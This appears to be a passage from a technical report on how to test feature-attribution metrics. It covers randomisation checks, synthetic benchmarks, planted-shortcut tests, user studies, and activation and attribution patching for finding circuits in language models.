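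That conclusion is too harsh for metrics that measure contributions. In a linear model with random weights, a black pixel still contributes zero. If most of the image is black, the correct contributions are mostly zero, so they can't look like pure noise.

Researchers still use the 2018 procedure. In 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a paper on a new image model, reported that the model's maps changed greatly after randomisation and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

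A failure is more informative, especially for metrics that alter the gradient during backpropagation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every metric that left the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation on images. A team debugging an image classifier therefore has good reason to avoid Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient, or at least to test it on a task where a random network would use the wrong part of the image.

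### Synthetic data with computable importance

Randomisation can show that an attribution depends on the model, but not that its scores are correct. To test correctness, researchers need a model whose correct importance scores they can calculate.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets with adjustable correlations between features. Each dataset's labels come from a formula that may be linear or may include curves or sudden jumps. A trained model may not have learned that formula exactly, so the benchmark calculates the trained model's true Shapley values instead of treating the formula as the answer.

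This requires the model's expected output for every set of known features, which depends on how the missing features relate to the known ones. Analysts can only estimate that relationship in real data, but they can calculate it in artificial data because they know the distribution, as with the expected left-arm reading of 0.9 in the blood-pressure example.

The table gives the results for a neural network trained on data with a correlation of 0.5 between features. SHAPR estimates Shapley values with conditional removal. MAPLE fits a local linear model using similar examples, L2X learns to select informative features, and breakDown greedily picks the features with the greatest effect.

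| Test | Better if | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true Shapley values | Higher | 0.81 | **0.93** | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | Higher | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| ROAR | Higher | 0.46 | **0.47** | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
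| Infidelity | Lower | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | **0.019** | 0.025 | 0.126 | 0.114 |

L2X beats SHAP on infidelity even though L2X's scores don't correlate with the true Shapley values, which is another reason not to choose a metric based on one test. Liu and colleagues also report a monotonicity test, on which every method scored between 0.52 and 0.56 and random scores got 0.53. The paper's text and formula define this test in opposite directions, so the small differences between methods mean little.

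SHAPR's lead over SHAP is hard to interpret because the benchmark defines the true values by conditional removal, which SHAPR was designed to estimate, whereas SHAP treats features as independent. Even exact interventional Shapley values would generally not correlate perfectly with the benchmark's true values. SHAP may be the better metric for a reader who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

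Correlated features affect the faithfulness test in a similar way. Liu and colleagues found that most methods scored above 0.9 on linear data with independent features, and that LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. But conditional removal hardly changes the output when another feature carries nearly the same information. An attribution that correctly gives all the importance to the left-arm reading would then look unfaithful, because the right-arm reading almost replaces it.

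### Why a linear model has several right answers

A benchmark that treats a linear model's coefficients as the true importance scores favours metrics that measure slopes. Some benchmarks could do this because the coefficients are easy to read, which makes a linear model look like an ideal test case.

The investor from the start of the report puts $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, and their capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Suppose the average investor puts $110,000 into x1 and $500 into x2.

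| What the score measures | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more dollar | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution compared with investing nothing | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Contribution compared with the average investor | −10,500 | 5,000 |

Each row is correct, but the rows differ on which investment matters most and whether x1 counts for or against the result. Wang and Wang make the same point about coefficients versus coefficients multiplied by inputs, and conclude that a test can fairly evaluate an explanation only if both have the same goal. A benchmark based on coefficients would mark gradient × input as wrong even when it works as intended.

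A metric that succeeds on a linear model may still fail on a neural network. A linear model has no interactions between features, so testing on one can't show how a metric handles them. Results can also differ between other types of model, as in XAI-Bench, where MAPLE did significantly worse on a decision tree than on linear regression or a neural network trained on the same data.

To make the tests more realistic, Liu and colleagues imitated a dataset of wines with 11 measurements and a quality rating. They generated artificial wines with the same correlations between measurements and rated each one based on the most similar real wines. They judged the imitation a good fit, partly because each measurement was distributed much as in the real data. Comparing one measurement at a time can miss unusual combinations, however, and they acknowledge that artificial and real data almost certainly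 differ. *AttributionLab* (2023) presents its fully synthetic settings as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

### Planting a shortcut

A planted shortcut keeps most of the realism. The researcher starts with real images, adds a feature that predicts the label, and trains a model on the modified images. It is hard to make sure the model uses the new feature, since it may rely on the original ones.

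*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pasted objects onto scenes and trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. The object network was 91.1% accurate on the combined pictures and 93.1% with the scene removed, but 9.7% with the scene alone, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the network relied more on objects than on scenes.

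Other datasets fail such a check. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. The dataset's creators had assumed that a correct attribution would point only to the background. But a model trained on the pictures was highly accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both, so an attribution to the animal could also have been correct.

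Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the original features useless. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and switch it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the labels are random and this limit is 50%. The researchers then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. Any model that reliably does better than 50% must be using the watermark or its absence. A model can identify a negative image by the empty corner, so an importance metric that highlights that corner is also correct.

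They measure how much importance falls inside the altered region R:

share = (sum of |aᵢ| over R) / (sum of |aᵢ| over the whole image)

With r at 0.5, they expect this share to be close to 100%.

The researchers trained 100 networks, each to tell apart two similar species of bird, with randomly assigned labels. The planted feature was a blur, a change in brightness or colour, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks were more than 95% accurate on new images, and they used these to compare the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No metric consistently placed close to 100% of the importance on the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when that region covered 40% of the image. A map that spread importance evenly would have scored 40%, so SHAP gave altered pixels, on average, only about three times as much importance as other pixels.

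A low share doesn't always mean that a viewer would miss the shortcut. Suppose a watermark covers 4% of the pixels and each of them scores 10 on average, while every other pixel scores 1. The watermark is obvious in the picture, but its share of the total score is only 29%, because the small scores elsewhere add up. A share below 100% can also be correct. High accuracy shows that the watermark decides the predicted class, but other pixels may raise or lower the model's output without changing the class.

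### When nobody knows the shortcut

A team that suspects a shortcut, such as the hospital's mark, can test for it directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that importance metrics are most useful for finding shortcuts nobody has thought of. Finding these is harder than passing a test with a planted shortcut, where the researcher knows which region to measure.

A metric may identify the right region without revealing the problem. Suppose all the photographs of one species came from a camera that made the birds look slightly redder, and the network relies on that colour. A faithful map will highlight the bird, because that is where the colour is, and score well on the planted test. Someone who doesn't know about the camera will see a highlighted bird and assume that the network recognises its shape, whereas a watermark in an empty corner would be much easier to notice.

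The planted test therefore gives a fairly optimistic estimate of how well people will find unknown shortcuts. A team can make the test more realistic by asking colleagues who don't know about the shortcut to describe what the model uses, based on the maps. The team can also include maps from a model without a planted shortcut, so that false alarms count too.

### A recipe for one's own data

The team with the chest-scan classifier could test its importance metrics as follows.

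1. Choose a mark like the ones that might occur by accident, and record the region it covers. Here it covers 4% of the scan.
2. Make a copy of the dataset and assign the labels "lesion" and "no lesion" at random. Set aside some scans for testing.
3. Add the mark to every scan whose new label is "lesion".
4. Train a new network on this copy, with the same design and training procedure as the real classifier.
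5. Check that the network uses the mark. On 100 test scans, a network that ignored it would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time, and 70 or more about once in 25,000 attempts. Then remove the mark from the scans that have it and add it to the others. The predictions should switch.
6. Calculate the share of importance inside the region for each metric, on scans with and without the mark. Compare it with the region's 4% of the area and with the share from an edge detector.
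7. Train a control network on scans with their true labels, adding the mark to half of them at random. If a metric highlights the mark equally strongly there, it may be responding to the mark's appearance instead of its use.
8. Repeat the test with other positions, sizes and kinds of shortcut.

Random labels give the clearest answer, but a network trained on them learns nothing about lesions, unlike the one in use. The team can also keep 80% of the labels. A network that is 95% accurate must then be using the mark, since the scans' original features would allow at most 80% accuracy. It may also be using the lesions, so the mark should get some of the importance, but nobody knows exactly how much.

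If one metric puts 60% of its importance inside the region and another puts 5% there, the first has passed. The team can use it to look for small marks in networks of this kind, and should investigate if it highlights an unexpected corner of a scan. But even if it highlights nothing unexpected for the real classifier, the classifier may still rely on a different kind of shortcut, such as the scan's overall contrast. Passing the test also doesn't show that the sizes of the metric's scores are accurate.

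If the network passed the check in step 5, the second metric has missed a feature that decides the predictions. The team shouldn't accept its maps as evidence that the real classifier ignores such marks, however sensible they look. If the network failed the check, it may not have used the mark at all, so the low share can't be used to judge the metric.

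## Testing whether the scores help people

An importance metric can detect a planted shortcut and still give users the wrong idea of what the model does, so finding out whether the scores help requires an experiment with people.

Many studies only ask participants whether they like an explanation or find it clear, and the answers are a poor guide to what participants have learned. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people heat maps that ranged from fully correct to 55% correct. Among those with the least correct maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That group correctly predicted 52.5% of the AI's decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

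Three kinds of experiment measure performance instead.

| Participant's task | Control condition | Outcome measure | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output on new inputs | The same examples with no explanation, or with one that ignores the model | Share of outputs predicted correctly | Treating a feeling of understanding as understanding |
| Catch the model's errors | The model's answer without an explanation | Share of right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected | Preferring explanations that make people accept everything |
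| Make a decision with the model's advice | The person alone, the model alone, and advice without an explanation | Accuracy of the final decision | Crediting the explanation with a gain that came from the advice |

### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gathered data from 1,150 people online. Each of their three experiments used eight groups, with about 240 participants in total who had passed checks on their effort. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Six groups also saw heat maps while studying, and each group's maps came from a different importance metric. Nobody saw heat maps during the tests, because a map that merely encoded the model's answer would have revealed it.

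One of the other two groups saw no maps. The last saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, drawn without using the model, to check whether any heat map helps by making people pay more attention. The researchers scored each group by

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

and combined the results of the three tests.

The first classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. Half of its answers that participants saw were wrong, so they could not predict its answers just by recognising the animal. By the third test, people without maps predicted 62.9% of its answers correctly, and people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1%. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Bold marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

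| Maps seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful metric for the huskies but had no significant benefit for the leaves, while the reverse was true of the gradient. No metric helped with the foxes, although groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The last row gives this only mixed support, since people shown maps that didn't depend on the model made slightly better predictions on the leaves than people given no explanation.

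They then compared each metric's utility with its score on the deletion test and found no clear relation. Some of the least useful metrics had the best faithfulness scores. This is a reason not to use a deletion score to predict what users will learn, but it is weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to them. They tested only six metrics per task, the metrics' maps also differed in appearance, and the deletion test has the problems described earlier.

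Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of a heat map without changing how it looked. Participants saw wavy curves whose class depended on whether a feature at a random position was a peak or a valley. The heat map was supposed to mark that position, but the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways by a fixed amount in each group. The map never showed whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on screen during the test without giving away the answer. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

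| Overlap of the map with the true feature | Mean accuracy | Difference from full overlap (Cohen's d) | Participants who could name the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.8 is large. So correctness affects understanding when nothing else varies. The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive.

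Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold because accuracy stopped falling once overlap dropped below 70%. But accuracy was already close to chance at that point and had little room to fall further. A steady decline to chance would produce much the same figures, in which case small losses of correctness might not be safe. Every group saw heat maps, so the study also can't show whether a poor map is worse than none. Nor did it use a real model, since the AI's decisions followed the researchers' rule exactly.

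### Catching the model's errors

Someone may learn to predict a model's typical behaviour and still miss its mistakes. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. A fourth saw a heat map from a separate program that finds the main object without using the classifier, and a fifth saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

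| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday objects and animals | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two-thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the image with an adversarial attack. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dog images. Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse at judging breeds.

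Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for an ordinary mix of everyday photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly. A rule that accepted every label above a set confidence was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw the confidence score and up to 88.8% for people who saw heat maps. At most about two points of the heat maps' advantage over the rule can be due to what they revealed about the classifier, because people who saw the heat map that ignored the classifier also beat the rule by six to eight points.

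The mix of right and wrong labels matters because explanations tended to make people accept more labels. On an ordinary mix of dog photographs, the similar images gave the best result, 82.9%, although they had done harm when most labels were wrong. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

The study also checked whether three automatic scores predict human accuracy. These were the pointing game and two measures of overlap with a box drawn around the object. Their correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. These scores measure plausibility, so the weak link is one more reason not to choose a metric by them, but faithfulness scores might or might not do better. The calculation also used only images that the classifier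 had labelled correctly. Accepting the label is always right for those images, so the correlations don't measure whether a well-placed heat map helps people catch errors.

A participant who rejects a wrong answer may just be lucky. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore includes a harder question about a model that predicts demand for bicycles. Participants choose from six options the range of a feature where the model makes substantial errors. Researchers can also plant the errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) did this in written solutions to school mathematics problems, which 129 students then reviewed.

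### Deciding with the model

In the third design, participants make the decision themselves. Seeing the model's prediction usually raises their accuracy even without an explanation, so almost any explanation shown with it will look useful when they are compared with unaided people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive text that had a stricter control, a heat map that highlighted words at random. If people do no better with real LIME scores than with random highlighting, the information in the scores isn't improving their decisions.

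In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read one written to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, and the explanations were prose rather than feature scores, but the result fits the earlier argument that a person and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone only if the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice.

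*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares explained advice with an alternative in which the person and the AI judge each case independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. Its data cover 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions under 16 kinds of explained advice. Independent judgement was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy, while independent judgement raised it by three percentage points. A hospital that wants better diagnoses should compare explanations with such alternatives as well as with one another.

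### What satisfaction ratings can support

Recent papers still rank importance metrics by preference. *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a classifier that finds reports of design shortcuts in software projects. Experts found both useful but generally preferred LIME because it was clearer and easier to use. The paper cites earlier work on similar reports in which SHAP was the less ambiguous of the two.

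In *ProfileXAI* (2025), by Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, SHAP got higher satisfaction ratings than LIME on two medical datasets, 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7 and 3.9. These ratings came from users simulated by a language model, and Corrales and colleagues leave validation with people to future work. LIME had better infidelity scores on both datasets, 0.30 and 0.08 against 0.36 and 0.23 for SHAP (lower is better). Someone choosing by the simulated satisfaction ratings would therefore have picked SHAP, despite its worse faithfulness results.

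A questionnaire can also ask people for something they cannot know. In *CafGa* (2025), experts chose the most helpful of three attributions, defined as the one that best informed them of the model's logic and correctness. They could say which one seemed informative, but checking whether it was right would have required testing the model. Experts may also disagree about which explanations seem right. In a thesis on student data, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) asked expert educators to judge explanations from methods that had disagreed about the same students. The educators found the explanations useful for deciding what to do, but disagreed about which ones to trust.

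Baer and colleagues measured how well ratings track performance. Across all their groups, correlations between ratings and accuracy were at most 0.24. With fully correct maps they were between 0.28 and 0.43, and with less correct maps most were near zero. So the ratings were somewhat informative about performance only when the maps were correct, which users normally can't check.

Ratings do show how people experience an explanation, such as whether they can read it and would be willing to use it again. A low rating for clarity is a good reason to redesign a chart. It is safest to collect both ratings and performance data and keep the two separate. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a study of heat maps for image models, did this with 42 participants. The explanation method affected participants' accuracy (F = 4.4, p < 0.01), which is the result that bears on whether the maps helped. It had no significant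 effect on how long they took. Participants strongly preferred the paper's own method.

### When a faithful metric does not help

If a team's metric passes the faithfulness tests but users do no better with it, switching to a more faithful metric is often the wrong response. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the maps in the best group were fully correct by design, yet only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions. The team should first ask users what they think the model is doing. In the same experiment, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting and never mentioned the curve underneath, which suggests they had trouble reading the map.

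When people misread the scores, the scores need to be presented differently. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared signed scores, which show whether a feature counts for or against an answer, with a version that sets all negative scores to zero. The researchers first listened to 20 students thinking aloud. Everyone with signed scores added up the evidence on each side. Those with the reduced version used several strategies. Some ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the scores, for instance guessing one type of wine whenever acidity scored above alcohol.

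In the main experiment, 335 people predicted a model's decisions about wine, income or forests. While the scores were on screen, people who saw the signed version did significantly better than those who saw no explanation and marginally better than those who saw the reduced version. This is partly because people can work out the answer by adding up the signed scores. People who had trained with either version also outperformed the untrained group once the scores were hidden, which is better evidence of learning, though the details varied by dataset. The experiment excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the general public would probably misread the scores more often.

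If users read the map correctly and still can't predict the model, they may need another kind of explanation. Colin and colleagues think this is what happened with the foxes, because a heat map can show that the classifier relied on the ears but not what it responded to there. Across three tasks, they found that metrics were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. The tasks differed in many other ways, but the explanation is plausible, and it implies that no importance metric would have helped with the foxes.

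One alternative is to show people similar training images, which worked better than every heat map for everyday photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' test. The images did harm with dog photographs, where most people struggle to tell similar breeds apart. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading study in which people relied more on a confident but mistaken AI when they were given examples than when they were given feature-based explanations. Swamy built models that are interpretable by design, which means replacing the model as well as the explanation. Each of these alternatives needs its own test with users.

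It makes sense to change the metric when its scores answer a different question from the one users face. Shapley values, for example, answer the wrong question for someone who must predict the effect of a small rise in income. It is riskier to adopt a less faithful metric because users performed better with it. They may lose that advantage when the model relies on an unexpected feature, so the test cases should include some where it does. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one metric on one task at about $50, so a team can usually afford to test several faithful metrics and a version with no explanation.

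## Choosing a metric for language models and their internal features

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of token t = exp(logit of t) / Σ exp(logit of k), summed over all tokens k

An importance metric explains a single number, so the analyst has to choose one of the model's outputs or combine several into one. The analyst also has to decide what to score, such as the words of the prompt or parts of the model itself.

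### Which number to explain

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in research on the internals of language models. Suppose only "Mary", "John" and "charity" can come next. The table uses invented logits to show the effect of removing part of the prompt.

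| Removed | Logits of Mary, John, charity | Fall in Mary's logit | Fall in Mary's probability | Fall in Mary's logit minus John's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 2, 1 | – | – | – |
| "gave" | 2, −1, −2 | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| The second "John" | 4, 4, 1 | 1 | 0.45 | **3** |
| "an apple" | 5, 2, 6 | 0 | **0.67** | 0 |

A different part of the prompt ranks first in each of the last three columns. Removing "gave" lowers all three logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Removing "an apple" leaves "John gave to", which makes "charity" a natural continuation and takes probability away from "Mary". Removing the second "John" leaves the giver unnamed, so the prompt no longer shows which of the two people receives the apple.

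The difference between two logits is a suitable metric for explaining why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". The alternative has to be one the reader cares about, because comparing "Mary" with "charity" would rank "an apple" as the most important part of the prompt. Mueller and colleagues chose to explain logit differences based on earlier experiments, but say that no choice is perfect.

Probability suits someone who wants to know what makes the model likely to write "Mary". But it flattens out as it approaches 1, which is a problem for gradient-based metrics. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. A word can therefore seem unimportant just because the model gives "Mary" a probability near 1. A logit by itself is the hardest to justify, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change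 what the model writes.

### Tokens, words and long answers

Readers think in words or sentences, but models process text as tokens, and different models split text differently. Mueller and colleagues left two of their models out of an arithmetic task because those models process each digit of a number separately.

Adding up token scores doesn't always give the right score for a word. If x2 and x3 in the earlier model f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3 were two halves of one word, their occlusion scores would add up to 8, although removing the whole word lowers the output by only 4. Choosing the unit first and removing all of its tokens together is safer.

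Repeated words cause two problems when tokens are scored separately. If a drug's name occurs ten times in a medical abstract, removing one occurrence may not change the model's output because the other nine remain. Repetitions can also fill a list of top tokens. In one abstract that Zhao and Aletras examined, the top 20% of tokens under DeepLIFT included repeated copies of the drug's name and of "from" and "in". Scoring all the occurrences of a word as one unit avoids both problems.

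Long answers need a further choice. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token t given the prompt and the answer so far)

Explaining the total log-probability of an answer can hide what influenced its most important token. Suppose a 100-token answer contains one decisive fact. A sentence in the prompt raises the log-probability of only the token that states the fact, by 4, while an instruction to write formally raises that of every token by 0.1. The instruction scores 10 for the whole answer and the sentence scores 4, even though the sentence has 40 times as much effect on the decisive token. Someone checking where the fact came from should explain that token's log-probability, preferably relative to that of a plausible wrong token.

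The words a model has already written in its answer are also part of its input. If the model writes "Mary, because she was hungry", the word "she" may depend mainly on the "Mary" already written, and the prompt is then assigned little importance for it. Keeping the answer fixed takes little compute, because one run of the model gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Letting the model write a new answer after each removal captures the prompt's full influence, but it takes much longer, and the analyst then needs a way to compare two different texts.

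### What to put in place of a removed token

Deleting a token moves the words after it and can break the grammar. A special "masked" marker is a normal input only for models trained on data with such markers. Some metrics use a list of zeros as the baseline for a token's internal representation, but no real word has that representation. All three methods can produce out-of-distribution inputs. For their partial-removal test, Zhao and Aletras also tried adding noise to each token's representation and altering the model's attention scores, but both worked less well than setting some of the numbers in the representation to zero.

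Replacing one word with another keeps the text natural, but the choice of replacement affects what the comparison tests. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer changes to "John", so the comparison tests how the model tells the giver from the recipient. If "Anna" replaces it, either of the other two could receive the apple, so the comparison tests how the model rules out John. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the altered prompt largely defines the task.

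### Patching parts of a model

The same replacement method works inside the model. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and update that list layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block that processes each token separately. An activation is the value one of these components produces for a given prompt. Researchers also score the connections between components, called edges, and look for a circuit, a small set of components and edges that carries out a task.

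Activation patching measures a component's effect directly:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the number to explain, L.
2. Run it on an altered prompt and save the component's activation, e′.
3. Run the original prompt again with e′ in place of the component's own activation, e.
4. Record the change in L.

effect = L(original prompt with e′ in place of e) − L(original prompt)

This needs an extra run for every component or edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) puts the number of runs needed to score every edge at two per edge per prompt. A model with 30,000 edges would need 60 million runs for 1,000 prompts.

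Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

estimated effect = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e, taken on the original prompt

Attribution patching is gradient × input with the altered prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scored every edge for a pair of prompts with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

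The estimate fails when L is flat at the original activation. Suppose L = 1 − ReLU(1 − e), the flat function from the start of the report, and the altered prompt gives e′ = 0.

| Method | Effect when e = 2 | Effect when e = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the slopes at the two ends | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1 | −1 |

Averaging the slopes at the two ends, one of the variants Méloux and colleagues tested, happens to give the right answer for e = 2 but not for e = 4. Integrated Gradients is right in both cases. One version moves the prompt's token representations gradually from the original to the altered prompt and averages ∂L/∂e over the steps. Mueller and colleagues use five steps, so this version takes about five times as much compute as attribution patching. Another version moves the internal activations themselves,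 which multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

A poor choice of L can make attribution patching fail for every component. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as L, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patching and can't go lower, so its gradient at that point is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

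Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). From the fitted line's slope of 0.53, they infer that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But if this is an ordinary least-squares line, these figures imply that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so most of the shallow slope would come from the weak correlation, not from a consistent doubling.

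Even exact patching can miss important components because it changes one at a time. Suppose L is the larger of two heads' activations, and both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching either head alone leaves L at 1, so both score zero, although patching both would lower L to 0. Patching in the other direction, by putting original activations into a run on the altered prompt, would show that either head alone is enough to raise L to 1. Both directions require access to the model's internals, so people who can only send prompts to a model online can't use them.

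### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same tasks. Each method ranks the edges of a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on as a circuit. All other edges take their activations from an altered prompt. The benchmark then calculates how much of the model's behaviour the circuit recovers:

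share recovered = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(whole model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the altered prompt. This is a form of sufficiency test. The main result is the distance between this share and 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, easy science questions |
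|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients over prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The names task is the one with Mary and John. Integrated Gradients over prompts had the best average score on the benchmark, though ordinary attribution patching was competitive and slightly better on the hardest science questions. Circuits made of whole components scored badly, partly because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large.

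Exact activation patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few prompts, because it is so slow, and that single-edge effects don't predict what happens when many edges change together. Exact patching also did badly on a model trained to contain a known circuit. It ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores and 81% for Integrated Gradients over activations. Too few prompts would normally push a result towards 50%, so something more systematic was probably wrong.

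A second score in MIB, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the correct answer. Integrated Gradients over prompts reached 3.20 for the Gemma-2 model on the names task. Such a circuit is useful for finding what helps the model succeed, but it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, so the distance score is better for explaining what the model does.

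*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that followed the benchmark, with eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from attribution patching, both versions of Integrated Gradients and a learned method that prunes edges. This raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the names task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for Integrated Gradients over prompts. For Qwen on multiple choice, the gain was only from 1.16 to 1.19, on a test of just 50 questions. Averaging makes more sense here than for occlusion and Shapley values, because three of the four methods estimate the same effect and some of their errors may cancel.

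Another team noticed that some edges helped on some prompts and hurt on others. They resampled the prompts, kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign, and changed how they selected among those. Their distance scores were among the best on most tasks, but on multiple choice with Llama they scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

Méloux and colleagues found the same instability in exact patching. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, an edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, and small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating the whole analysis on resampled prompts and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap.

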